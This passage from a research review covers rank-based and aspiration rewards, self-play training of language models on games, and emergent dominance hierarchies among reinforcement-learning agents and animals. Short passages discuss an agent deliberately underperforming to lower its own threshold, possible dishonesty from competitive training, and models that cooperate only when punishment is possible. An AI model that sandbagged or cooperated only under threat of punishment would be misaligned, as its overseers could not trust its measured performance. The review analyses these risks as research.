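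On problems with ten boxes, Laterre and colleagues compared training on the raw score with training on ranked rewards, using thresholds at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. All three ranked versions learned faster and reached higher scores. The researchers suggest this is because a perfect packing's raw score is barely higher than the next best, 0.96, whereas ranking can give the two packings rewards of +1 and −1. If so, the benefit came from widening the gap between the top scores, and another formula that did the same might have worked as well.

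The threshold that was best in training was not the best afterwards. The 75th percentile gave the fastest learning, but the 50th did better on test problems and on larger problems with 20 to 50 boxes. The method also has trouble when problems differ in difficulty, because a good solution to a hard problem may fall below a threshold set by easy ones. (A group-relative baseline avoids this by comparing answers to the same question.)

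A program could in principle lower its own threshold by doing badly for a while. The training doesn't encourage this, because it credits each solution only with that solution's reward, not with easier rewards later. Training an agent to beat its own record is therefore safer than training it to beat a rival it can sabotage.

### Expectations and aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, studied a related reward because they wanted to know why people get used to good fortune and keep comparing what they have with what they want. Their agents learned from

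reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ).

Here r is the task reward, and Q is the agent's current estimate of how much future reward its action will bring. The second term compares the reward with this estimate, which changes with experience, and the third compares the reward with an aspiration level ρ that the designer chooses. The three weights lie between 0 and 1.

The agents looked for food in a small grid with walls and earned 1 point for every step they spent on the food. The researchers tried many combinations of weights and aspirations, judged the agents by task reward alone, and reported the best agent of each type.

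| Environment | Task reward only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in place and the agent can remain there | 1,322 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent jumps to a random square after reaching the food | 383 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Larger grid, with a random jump after reaching the food | below 103 | 103 | 130 |

The comparison agents had an extra setting to tune, which gave them some advantage in a contest between the best of each type. But the gaps are large, and a simpler example shows why. In a row of four squares with food on the last, an ordinary agent gets zero on the first three, so it has no reason to prefer a new square to one it has already visited, and it wanders until it happens on the food. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 gets −0.95 on each empty square. It learns to expect a loss on squares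 it has visited and still expects zero from the rest, so it keeps moving to new ones.

Both added terms also helped when the food moved. The ordinary agent had learned to value the old location so highly that it stayed there long after the food had gone. An agent with expectations or aspirations valued the location less to begin with and was penalized as soon as the food disappeared, so it left sooner.

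An aspiration that is too high makes every option look bad. In the larger grid, the comparison agent sometimes took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Reaching the food sent it back to squares it associated with repeated losses, so it began to avoid the food. Adding the expectation term prevented this, and so did lowering the aspiration by 10 percent halfway through.

Comparison also didn't help in a test with ten slot machines whose average payouts were almost the same. Comparison agents earned about as much as ordinary ones, although their own reward formula gave those payouts much lower scores.

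### Why subtracting a constant can only change exploration

Subtracting a fixed aspiration can't change which behavior is best in a task of fixed length. Over T steps,

sum of (r − ρ) = (sum of r) − T × ρ.

Every policy loses the same amount, so the policy that earns the most task reward still scores highest. This would not hold if the agent could end the task early, because it would then lose ρ for each extra step. Dubey and colleagues' agents ran for a fixed number of steps, so the comparison term must have helped by changing how they explored while they learned.

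These agents start with an estimate of zero for every action and discount future rewards by a factor of γ per step. Subtracting ρ from each reward lowers all the correct estimates by ρ/(1 − γ) but leaves the starting estimates at zero, so untried actions look better than they are. The agent makes exactly the same choices as one that receives the ordinary reward but starts with an estimate of ρ/(1 − γ) for every action. With ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, that starting estimate is 90, and the most any square can be worth is 100.

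Engineers already use high starting estimates to encourage exploration. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison cannot be reduced to this technique. That may be true when the aspiration changes over time, but comparison with a fixed aspiration is algebraically identical to using high starting estimates if the starting estimates match. A dedicated exploration method did better than comparison in another slot-machine test, where one machine paid clearly more than most of the others. It earned 4,876 points, against 4,649 for a fixed aspiration and 4,384 for the task reward alone.

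The expectation term effectively makes the agent discount the future more heavily, rather than subtracting a constant. Under the learning rule, the agent's estimates settle as though the discount factor were γ/(1 + w₂) instead of γ, so a weight of only 0.1 turns a discount factor of 0.99 into 0.9. This can change which policy the agent prefers, so exploration may not explain all of the term's effect.

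None of these agents compared itself with another agent. The experiments show that measuring reward against a standard can speed up learning, but they give no reason to expect that this would give agents a preference for beating others.

### One model in both seats

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to train language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker), and a negotiation game in which players trade resources they value differently. One model played both sides, and the prompt told it which side it was on. On each turn it wrote some reasoning and then a move. At the end of the game, the winner received a reward of +1 and the loser −1, or both received 0 for a draw.

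Each seat needs its own baseline to correct for advantages such as moving first. Suppose a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns −1, and the first player wins 70 percent of games and loses the rest. The first player's average reward is 0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. A single average over both seats is always zero, so subtracting it corrects nothing. With a baseline for each seat, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, which better reflects how much good play contributed to each win.

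These baselines leave the average update unchanged, but the noise they remove mattered. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines and kept the same reward for winning, the model gradually stopped reasoning before making a move. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent.

When training used the baselines, the skills carried over to other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, trained only on games, but its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 winning games from a much larger model reached 39.7.

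Liu and colleagues also trained the model against fixed opponents. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed. Training against either of two stronger models helped at first, but the gains leveled off and were smaller on the reasoning tests than those from self-play. Against one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner won none of its games after 16 training steps and 62.5 percent after 384. The self-play model won between 50 and 53 percent of its games against its own recent versions throughout training.

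The researchers read the rising win rate as a sign that the learner was exploiting its opponent's weaknesses. Ordinary learning would also raise the win rate, so the weaker result on the reasoning tests is better evidence of exploitation. Every version of the model was trained to win, so the comparison tests the effect of the opponent, not the reward. It supports the idea that self-play works as a curriculum that gets harder as the learner improves.

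Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, found a similar pattern with a related method, in which a higher win rate in training can accompany worse transfer. A model that learned tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert scored 88 when it moved first, compared with 75 for a model that learned by self-play. On Connect Four, which neither had practiced, the self-play model scored 31 and the fixed-expert model scored 20. A model that learned Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero on all five other games.

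### What else could explain the gain

Some of the improvement after self-play may come from learning to follow instructions and make legal moves rather than from learning strategy. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 percent of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing random moves won 24.5 percent.

The games may have mostly brought out reasoning that the untrained models could already do, and the pattern of gains fits this reading. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the reasoning average to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games, although Kuhn poker uses only a few cards and a round or two of betting. The three models without instruction training gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points from the full set of games. An instruction-tuned Llama model gained 2.0 points, and a model that had already learned from long reasoning examples gained 1.4.

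Liu and colleagues favor a different explanation, that the model learns ways of thinking from games. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model split a problem into cases in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions. These figures show that the model used similar methods in both settings, but not that it learned them from the games or needed a reward for winning to do so.

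### How much the reward for winning adds

Li and colleagues provide better controls, because they separated learning from games into two stages. They first had GPT-5 write new two-player games inside templates whose code assigns the rewards, and tested each game automatically for errors. This added 26 games to the three used by Liu and colleagues. A large model, Qwen3-32B, then played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to reproduce its reasoning and moves, a process called distillation. The smaller models were rewarded for winning only in the second stage, when they played against themselves.

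The control groups copied the same teacher and had the same training budget. One copied the teacher's play in only the three older games. Another copied its solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems that were not games. A third copied its game moves with the reasoning deleted. The table gives each model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mistral-Nemo | GLM-4-9B |
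|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 43.1 | 54.3 |
| Copying moves without reasoning | 28.8 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Copying solutions to non-game problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 61.8 |
| Copying play in the three older games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 42.7 | 62.7 |
| Copying play in the full set of games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| Full set, then self-play with the older baseline | 62.7 | 72.0 | 47.3 | 64.9 |
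| Full set, then self-play with a new baseline | 64.9 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points in total, but 17.0 of them came from copying a teacher, when it was not rewarded for winning. Most of that gain did not require games, since copying non-game solutions added 15.3 points. Without the teacher's reasoning to copy, the models learned to answer immediately, and all of them did worse than before training.

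Three of the four models did better after training on the game data, which needed no human-written answers, than after training on non-game solutions that the researchers had checked for correctness. Qwen3-4B-Base even scored higher in mathematics with the game data, 45.7 compared with 40.6. The exception, Mistral-Nemo, scored 5.8 points higher with the non-game solutions.

Self-play added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, about an eighth of its total gain, and 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points for the other three models. Only these gains in the table could come from rewarding the model for winning, and there are reasons to doubt that the reward caused all of them.

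The gain depended heavily on the baseline. The older baseline, from Liu and colleagues, keeps a separate average for each version of each game, which is unreliable when the model plays most versions only a few times. The new baseline also uses results from similar games. Neither changes the reward for winning, but with the older baseline Qwen3-4B-Base gained only 0.2 points and two of the models got slightly worse.

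Li and colleagues also report the self-play scores from a selected checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), while the copying scores come from the end of training. Picking among several checkpoints can make a method look a little better than it is. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain for Qwen3-4B-Base, which stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint tested with the new baseline.

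The researchers did not train a model from the same distilled starting point with a reward for something other than winning, which would have been the most useful comparison. The non-game problems had known answers, so the researchers could have rewarded correct solutions for the same number of steps. Without that run, it is unclear whether almost any further reinforcement learning would have added the same 2.4 points.

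Improvements in winning and reasoning were also only loosely connected. On game variants that neither model had practiced, self-play on the three older games raised the share of matches won against a fixed opponent from 26.7 to 33.5 percent. Self-play on the full set raised it from 39.7 to 42.5 percent. The model trained on the three older games therefore improved more as a player, but it gained slightly less on the reasoning benchmarks, 1.9 points compared with 2.4. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results do not suggest that transfer grows with the ability to win.

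Self-play can also stop being useful training. As Qwen3-4B-Base practiced the three older games, the share of draws rose from 7 to 25 percent, and there is less to learn when most games end the same way. On the full set, with the new baseline, draws fell from 7 to 5 percent. Variety helped in the copying stage too, where using 23 game families instead of 4, with the same number of recorded games, raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5.

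### Training on a game that both players win

If the reward for winning caused the transfer, training on a cooperative game should help less. An experiment by Yuan and colleagues partly tests this. They trained four models from Qwen3-4B by self-play: one on tic-tac-toe, one on Kuhn poker, one on a small version of Hanabi, and one on all three games. Hanabi is a card game in which the players share a single score and must help each other with hints.

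They then gave the models mathematics and science questions in three settings. In the first, a model answered alone. In the second, copies of the model argued for opposing answers before a judge. In the third, copies worked together on an answer. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Trained on | Alone | Debating | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
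| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The cooperative game improved reasoning about as much as the competitive ones, so transfer does not require a rival. Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive training helps more in debate and cooperative training in joint work, but the evidence for this is thin. The Hanabi and poker models had the same average score in joint work. In debate, the Hanabi model scored 0.8 points lower than the poker model, and one of the benchmarks has only 30 questions, so a single answer on it moves the average by almost half a point.

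The games also differ in length, rules and hidden information, as well as in whether the players compete, so even a clear difference between the models would not have shown that the reward caused it.

### Honesty, cooperation and rivalry

Training to win could also make a model more willing to mislead others or harm a rival on other tasks. The benchmarks in these studies only score answers as right or wrong, so they would not show whether a model that got better at mathematics had also become less honest.

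Liu and colleagues tested their models on Truth and Deception, a game in which one player tries to mislead the other about a fact. After self-play training that did not include this game, Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate rose from 49.6 to 84.0 percent. But an instruction-tuned version of the model with no self-play already won 75.5 percent, so much of the rise may reflect general competence. Misleading the opponent is also part of the game, so a model that does it well there may still be honest with a user.

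In one of the debates run by Yuan and colleagues, the tic-tac-toe model noted that it was on the negative side and reasoned that it should find a different answer and convince the judge. Its instructions gave it that role, so this isn't evidence of dishonesty. To measure honesty, the researchers could have compared the answer each model gave alone with the one it defended in debate, and checked whether competitive training made the two differ more.

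Yuan and colleagues examined how copies of a model failed when debating science questions. After training on all three games, the copies ignored each other's contributions less often and kept to the task more. The researchers classify such failures as "inter-agent misalignment", by which they mean poor coordination, not conflicting goals. The improvement therefore doesn't show what a model would do if it could gain at its partner's expense. Neither does a high Hanabi score, which shows only that a model can cooperate when both players want the same thing.

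A model's ability is a poor guide to how often it cooperates. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models play 38 standard games from economics. The models coordinated in similar ways and reasoned a similar number of steps ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and scores on capability benchmarks did not predict these rates. Affonso did not train the models, so the results can't show whether competitive training reduces cooperation. They do mean that better reasoning scores after self-play are not evidence that a model still cooperates as much as it did before.

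The results of such a test can depend on which conditions it includes. In Affonso's games, the newest Google models cooperated as long as the other player could punish them and always defected once punishment was impossible. They would have looked reliably cooperative in a test that always allowed punishment.

Researchers could run these tests on the models Yuan and colleagues have released. They could have the tic-tac-toe, poker and Hanabi models play a game with no chance of punishment, or let each model give up some of its own score to lower a rival's. Any difference between the models might still come from the games they were trained on. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train language models on one game under several payoffs, as the Pong experiment did with much simpler agents.

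## Dominance hierarchies among agents rewarded only for their own payoff

A stable ranking can form among agents even when their reward includes neither rank nor a rival's score. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents that met in pairs, and each agent learned only from the points it earned. In each pair, one agent learned to press its claim and the other learned to yield, and the outcomes across a group's fifteen pairs usually ranked the six agents in a strict order. The game's payoffs explain most of this without assuming that the agents desire status.

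### What a settled order is worth

The agents played Chicken, a standard game in which two players each choose "hawk" (press) or "dove" (yield) without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the agent's own points.

| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

The better move depends on how often the opponent presses. If the opponent plays hawk with probability p, then on average

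dove earns −2p, and hawk earns 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p.

Hawk and dove do equally well when the opponent presses with probability p = 5/13, or about 38 percent. Hawk is better against an opponent that presses less often, and dove against one that presses more often.

If both agents play hawk 5 times in 13, they are in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing its own strategy, but the outcome is bad for both. They collide in 15 percent of rounds, and in 38 percent they both yield and nobody gets the prize. Each agent averages −0.77 points per round. If one agent always plays hawk and the other always yields, they earn 5 and −2 per round, an average of 1.5.

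Learning tends to push a pair away from the mixed equilibrium. Suppose one agent presses (plays hawk) 45 percent of the time. Its opponent loses an average of 0.9 points by yielding and 1.75 by pressing, so it learns to yield more. Once the opponent presses only 30 percent of the time, the first agent gains an average of 0.5 points by pressing and loses 0.6 by yielding, so it learns to press more. This continues until one agent nearly always presses and the other nearly always yields. A small chance difference early in training can determine which agent takes which role.

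### Six agents and fifteen pairs

Rachum and colleagues call their six-player version Chicken Coop. Each episode pairs the agents at random, and each pair plays one round. An agent sees only a number that identifies its opponent. It has no information about earlier rounds, its own record, or how the other agents treat one another. Each agent has its own neural network, which a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO updates after every 512 episodes.

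The researchers adapted their measures from studies of animals. An agent's aggressiveness is the share of rounds in which it plays hawk. The rapport of two agents is the difference between their aggressiveness toward each other. If A plays hawk in 90 percent of its meetings with B, and B does so in 10 percent, their rapport is 0.8. A rapport above 0.55 counts as a dominance relationship, in which the more aggressive agent is dominant and the other subordinate. (The name is misleading, since two agents that always yield to each other have a rapport of zero, as do two that always fight.)

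In a strict order, each agent presses everyone below it and yields to everyone above it. The payoffs then work out as follows.

| Rank | Opponents dominated | Aggressiveness | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The trained agents' aggressiveness settled near such evenly spaced levels. Only the lowest agent earns less than the −0.77 it would average in the mixed equilibrium. It can't improve its position alone, because playing hawk against five committed hawks would earn it −10.

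Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations, which reached 248 different hierarchies. No hierarchy appeared in more than three populations. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A.

Cycles are much rarer than chance would produce. Only 720 of the 32,768 ways fifteen pairs can settle, about 2 percent, are strict orders, so if each pair had settled independently by a coin toss, almost all the populations would have had cycles. An agent's dealings with different opponents must therefore be connected. One possibility is that the agent uses the same network for all of them, so learning to press one opponent makes it more likely to press the next. Another is that the random starting settings make some networks more aggressive than others. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

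The strict order each population reached appears to be random. Drawing one of the 720 strict orders at random for each of about 283 populations would produce about 234 different orders on average, close to the 231 observed.

### Recognizing the opponent

The researchers also tested whether agents need to know whom they are facing. They replaced the opponent's number with a random one in 0 to 100 percent of rounds, in steps of 10 percent, and trained ten populations at each step. Rapport fell as opponents became harder to identify. The reward and the learning method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that recognition helps cause the hierarchies.

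An agent that can't tell its opponents apart can't press some and yield to others. The payoffs would still allow an arrangement in which two agents always press (hawks) and four always yield (doves). Each hawk would meet the other hawk in a fifth of its rounds and average 2 points, while each dove would average −0.8. A dove that switched to hawk would do slightly worse, averaging −1. This arrangement is stable, but the group averages only 0.13 points per agent, compared with 1.5 when every pair has its own settled relationship.

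### How the order survives challenges

A subordinate that plays hawk against a dominant agent usually meets another hawk and gets −10 instead of the −2 it would get by playing dove. Rachum and colleagues describe this as punishment, and every agent except the lowest acts as an enforcer.

When the subordinate challenges, it loses 8 points and the dominant agent loses 15, because the dominant agent gets −10 instead of its usual 5. The dominant agent still presses because its opponent has usually yielded. It can't be defending its position for the sake of future rounds, as a person might, because each episode has only one round and training credits a move only with the points it earns in that round. Pressing remains the better choice unless the subordinate challenges in more than 38 percent of their meetings. The subordinate will normally have learned to stop long before that, since every challenge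 lowers its own score.

An established order can also shape how newcomers treat one another. The researchers took ten trained populations and replaced some or all members of each with untrained agents, which took the numbers of the agents they replaced. They did this 30 times per population for each number of experienced agents from zero to four, then trained the newcomers. They compared the relationship between each pair of newcomers with the one between the two agents they had replaced. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80 percent of these relationships ran in the same direction as the old ones, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

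The newcomers never met the agents they replaced, so information about the old ranking had to come from the experienced agents. An agent that used to rank third still plays hawk against the numbers that ranked below it and yields to those that ranked above it. A newcomer with a high-ranking number therefore finds that hawk often succeeds, while one with a low-ranking number is repeatedly punished for playing it. If the newcomers keep these habits when they meet each other, much of the old order returns.

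This account also predicts how well transmission works. An experienced agent can reveal the order of two newcomers only if it ranked between the agents they replaced, because otherwise it treats both newcomers the same. Two randomly chosen experienced agents would reveal the order of half the newcomer pairs on average. If the newcomers got all of those right and settled the rest at random, the median group would reproduce five of its six relationships, or 83 percent, which is close to the observed figure.

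Rachum and colleagues suggest that the newcomers could teach a third population, and so on indefinitely. Errors would probably accumulate if only two agents moved each time.

### When some agents are stronger

No agent in Chicken Coop is a better fighter than another, so rank cannot reflect ability. Animals differ in strength, and in 2021 the biologist Olof Leimar built a model in which they learn about these differences by fighting. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) extended this model to include injuries and different rewards for rank.

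In the extended model, individuals in groups of eight meet in pairs, and each chooses an aggressive or a submissive action. Each has a rough impression of its strength relative to its opponent. If both are aggressive, they fight, and the weaker one suffers a larger penalty. They learn by the actor-critic method, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts both how they choose actions and how much reward they expect.

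Individuals also receive a "perceived reward" for acting aggressively. They inherit the size of this reward and their learning rates, and traits that lead to more offspring spread over thousands of simulated generations. The model allocates some or all offspring by rank, so it rewards rank through evolution even though its learning rule has no term for rank. Chicken Coop doesn't reward rank through either evolution or learning, so it is stronger evidence that a hierarchy can form without a rank reward.

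In Leimar and Bshary's model, most pairs settled their dominance relationship in their first contest, and stronger individuals usually ranked higher. The average correlation between rank and fighting ability was 0.85 to 0.89 in most versions. It fell to 0.75 to 0.80 when only the top individual gained offspring from its rank, because the order of the others then mattered less.

Whether high- or low-ranked individuals fought more depended on how rank affected reproduction. When all offspring depended on rank and each step up brought the same gain, the lowest-ranked individuals fought more than the highest and suffered more damage. When only the top rank brought a benefit and most offspring were shared equally, the lowest-ranked individuals fought less than the top ones. Leimar and Bshary interpret the second result as weak individuals opting out of a contest they have little chance of winning.

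When fighting caused no injuries and carried no risk of death, however, individuals kept fighting and no hierarchy formed. Chicken works the same way. If each agent lost 1 point in a collision instead of 10, hawk would be the better move whatever the opponent did, so both agents would always play it.

The model also produces winner and loser effects. As the review *Game theory in biology* explains, a winner effect occurs when a win makes an individual more likely to beat opponents it has never met, and a loser effect occurs when a loss does the opposite. These effects arise in the model because individuals generalize what they learn from one opponent to others, which resembles the carryover that may explain why Chicken Coop has so few cycles. In Leimar's earlier model, however, very strong winner and loser effects could slow the formation of a hierarchy or prevent it, especially in large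 groups.

### A hierarchy without any reward

DomWorld, an older computer model, produces hierarchies among agents that don't learn from reward at all. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022), in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, used a version in which agents move around and attack any other agent that comes too close. Each agent has a dominance score, and

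chance of winning = own score ÷ (own score + opponent's score).

After a fight, the winner's score rises and the loser's falls by the same amount. The change equals the winner's prior chance of losing multiplied by a setting for the intensity of aggression, so an upset changes the scores more than an expected win. If two agents each have a score of 10 and the intensity is 9, their scores after one fight are 14.5 and 5.5, and the winner has a 72.5 percent chance of winning a rematch. Losers also flee, so they end up near the edge of the group, where they mostly meet others of similar rank.

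Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk compared groups of four agents in the DomWorld model with groups of four hens. They raised the intensity of aggression in the model until its hierarchies were as linear as those of the hens, so the match in linearity is not independent evidence for the model. Some other features matched without being tuned. For example, about half the attacks among both agents and hens came in unbroken runs by one individual against another. But reversals, in which the previous loser of a pair won the next fight, came earlier among the hens, with 51 percent occurring in the first 60 interactions, compared with 9 percent in DomWorld.

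Removing the winner-loser effect from DomWorld roughly doubled the frequency of reversals, from 3.9 to 8.5 percent of interactions, but barely affected linearity, which went from 98 to 96 percent. The agents in this version had fixed scores taken from the end of the full simulations, so they were already unequal when they started. The test shows that such inequality can maintain a linear order without the effect, but it doesn't show that equal agents would develop one.

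### Comparisons with animals

Rachum and colleagues compared Chicken Coop with data on hens and mice. In 14 groups of four hens, as among the agents, individuals tended to keep their positions, whether high or low. The researchers also compared 20 groups of 12 male mice with 30 populations of 12 agents, measuring how often each rank belonged to a single individual instead of a group tied in a cycle. In both mice and agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle.

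The similarity with the mice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the agents' learning rate to make the two sets of results as similar as possible. Arithmetic also partly explains why ranks are clearer at the ends of the hierarchy than in the middle. A cycle needs at least three individuals, so a three-way tie can include the top rank in only one way (ranks 1, 2 and 3) but can include rank 6 in three ways. Almost any hierarchy with a few small cycles scattered through it would show the same pattern.

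Animals may also use information about rank that the agents never receive. The review *Neural systems that facilitate the representation of social rank* describes extensive behavioral evidence that animals know their own rank and the ranks of others. For example, subordinates in many species watch more dominant individuals closely. In *Social Feedback and the Emergence of Rank in Animal Society*, Hobson and DeDeo (2015) observed two newly formed groups of captive monk parakeets. After about a week, the birds began to direct more of their aggression at birds close to them in rank.

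Simple rules seem to be more common. *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (2018) found that 77 percent of the groups it analyzed followed a rule of directing aggression at lower-ranked animals, while 22 percent had more complex patterns, such as focusing on close competitors. The trained agents in Chicken Coop are also aggressive toward those ranked below them, but they couldn't focus on close competitors even if they had learned to recognize them, because the program chooses their opponents.

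### Hierarchies in other tasks

Chicken Coop's designers chose a game with two opposed stable outcomes, each favoring one player, as their definition of a dominance relationship requires. The experiment therefore shows how learning agents choose between these outcomes, but not how often ordinary tasks have such outcomes.

A task can create a game of Chicken even when nobody writes that game's payoffs into the reward. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a grid without colliding. Each earned a reward for reaching the opposite side, a large penalty for a collision, and a small penalty for every moment it took. The starting positions were symmetric, so the agents could have shared the work of avoiding each other. Instead, one learned to go straight to its target, and the other learned to step aside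 or wait. The agent that went straight was the one that had happened to find its reward first.

Agents could face the same tension between going first and avoiding a collision at doorways, on roads or when sharing equipment. But two agents are too few to show whether a larger group would form a hierarchy, and yielding in this task causes only a short delay.

Agents can also form a hierarchy when they share a goal. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three agents to push a box past obstacles. They measured how strongly each agent's actions depended on the states of the others, and counted an agent as a leader if the others depended heavily on it. Leadership often shifted as the task changed from pushing straight to turning, but with some random starting settings, one agent led throughout.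 The leader takes nothing from its teammates, so this is a hierarchy of influence rather than dominance.

Differences in ability can also grow over generations. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026) simulates agents that look for food in groups of three and choose one member as a temporary "speaker". More able agents were more likely to become speakers, and ability also affected how much food agents received and how many offspring they had. Offspring inherited roughly the stronger parent's ability, with random mutations. Stable hierarchies emerged reliably only when mutations were large, while initial differences between agents mainly affected how a hierarchy began. The agents followed fixed rules and did not learn, so these results can't show whether learning agents would amplify differences in ability in the same way.

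### Whether the agents want status

An agent in Chicken Coop scores more points with each step up the dominance order, and being dominant carries no penalty. An agent pursuing only points would therefore behave the same as one pursuing rank. Rachum and colleagues propose adding a penalty for dominance, which could make the two behave differently if it were large enough.

For example, suppose each play of hawk carried an extra 6-point penalty. Pressing an opponent that yields would then earn −1, while yielding to it would earn 0, so an agent that cared only about points should stop pressing. But this test would not be meaningful for existing Chicken Coop agents. They see only the opponent's number, so without further training they would ignore the new penalty and keep pressing out of habit. If they were trained further, they would learn to stop through ordinary learning from reward.

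A useful test would need agents that can see their own rank and the current penalty for pressing. Experimenters could vary the penalty during training so that agents learn to take it into account, then check whether they still accept penalties larger than a high position is worth in order to keep it. The policies in Chicken Coop are much simpler. Each is a set of five probabilities of playing hawk, one for each opponent, and does not represent the hierarchy as a whole.

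The agents also couldn't share the prize fairly by taking turns, because that requires a memory of the last round or some shared signal, and Chicken Coop provides neither. If two agents took turns pressing, each would average 1.5 points, the same as the average in a settled dominance relationship, but neither would always lose. Giving the agents a memory would show whether they still form a hierarchy when they can take turns instead.

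Even without such an alternative, the hierarchies were stable only under some training conditions. In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, agents held one rank for a while and then moved to another. This is probably because large updates sometimes carry an agent's hawk rate across the 38 percent threshold, and the feedback that created the relationship then starts to reverse it. Rachum and colleagues used only one learning method in their main experiments, so other methods might also give less stable results.

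Biological models suggest how a taste for pressing could develop separately from the payoff. In *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) modeled animals that learn by reinforcement in games similar to Chicken. They found that evolution readily produces biases in how much the animals value different actions. The perceived reward for aggression in Leimar and Bshary's model is a similar trait. In these models, an individual may find aggression rewarding beyond what it gains from an encounter, because selection acts on the learning process. Chicken Coop has no such selection, and its agents learn only from the points in the table.

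## How language models act when told they are ranked against peers

Language models learn from human writing, which often describes bosses, rivals and league tables, so they might respond to rank without being rewarded for it. Researchers have tested this by telling a model that it is senior to its partner, that a competitor is ahead, or that only one contestant will survive. These studies only prompt models, so they show the dispositions that existing models have. They do not test what models would learn if they were rewarded for rank.

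### Senior and junior labels

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted a 1972 experiment in which Air Force personnel judged ambiguous images alongside a partner they believed to hold a different rank. In the new version, two model instances rated the same movie review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Each then learned its partner's status and rating and could revise its own rating. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 toward its partner's. Each row of the table covers about 500 trials.

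| First model | Second model | Labels | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | first senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-3.5-turbo | first senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-3.5-turbo | equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-3.5-turbo | none | 75.8% | 75.4% |
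| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-3.5-turbo | first junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Prompts that called one copy of a model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgment took precedence, produced a gap of 35 percentage points between the two. In a pilot that described only the models' credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points and not statistically significant. Barkett points out that a model that gives way when told whose judgment takes precedence may just be following instructions.

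Barkett also concludes that real differences in capability outweigh labels. Labels did fail to produce a hierarchy when they contradicted capability. When the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo was called senior, the stronger model did not defer noticeably more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. But capability did not produce a hierarchy either, since the two models deferred almost equally often when they had equal labels or none. Barkett's "pure capability effect" comes from comparing GPT-3.5-turbo's 77.9 percent with GPT-4.1-nano's 44.1 percent, which may only show that one model revises its ratings more readily than the other.

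GPT-4.1-nano deferred more often to GPT-3.5-turbo than to a copy of itself, possibly because different models disagree more often and so have more chances to defer. Two copies of one model probably often give the same rating, and the trial then counts as no deference because neither can move toward the other. Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative ability, but without labels, each received only one number from its partner. The clearest result in the mixed pairs is that the senior label halved GPT-4.1-nano's deference, while no label changed GPT-3.5-turbo's by more than 4 points.

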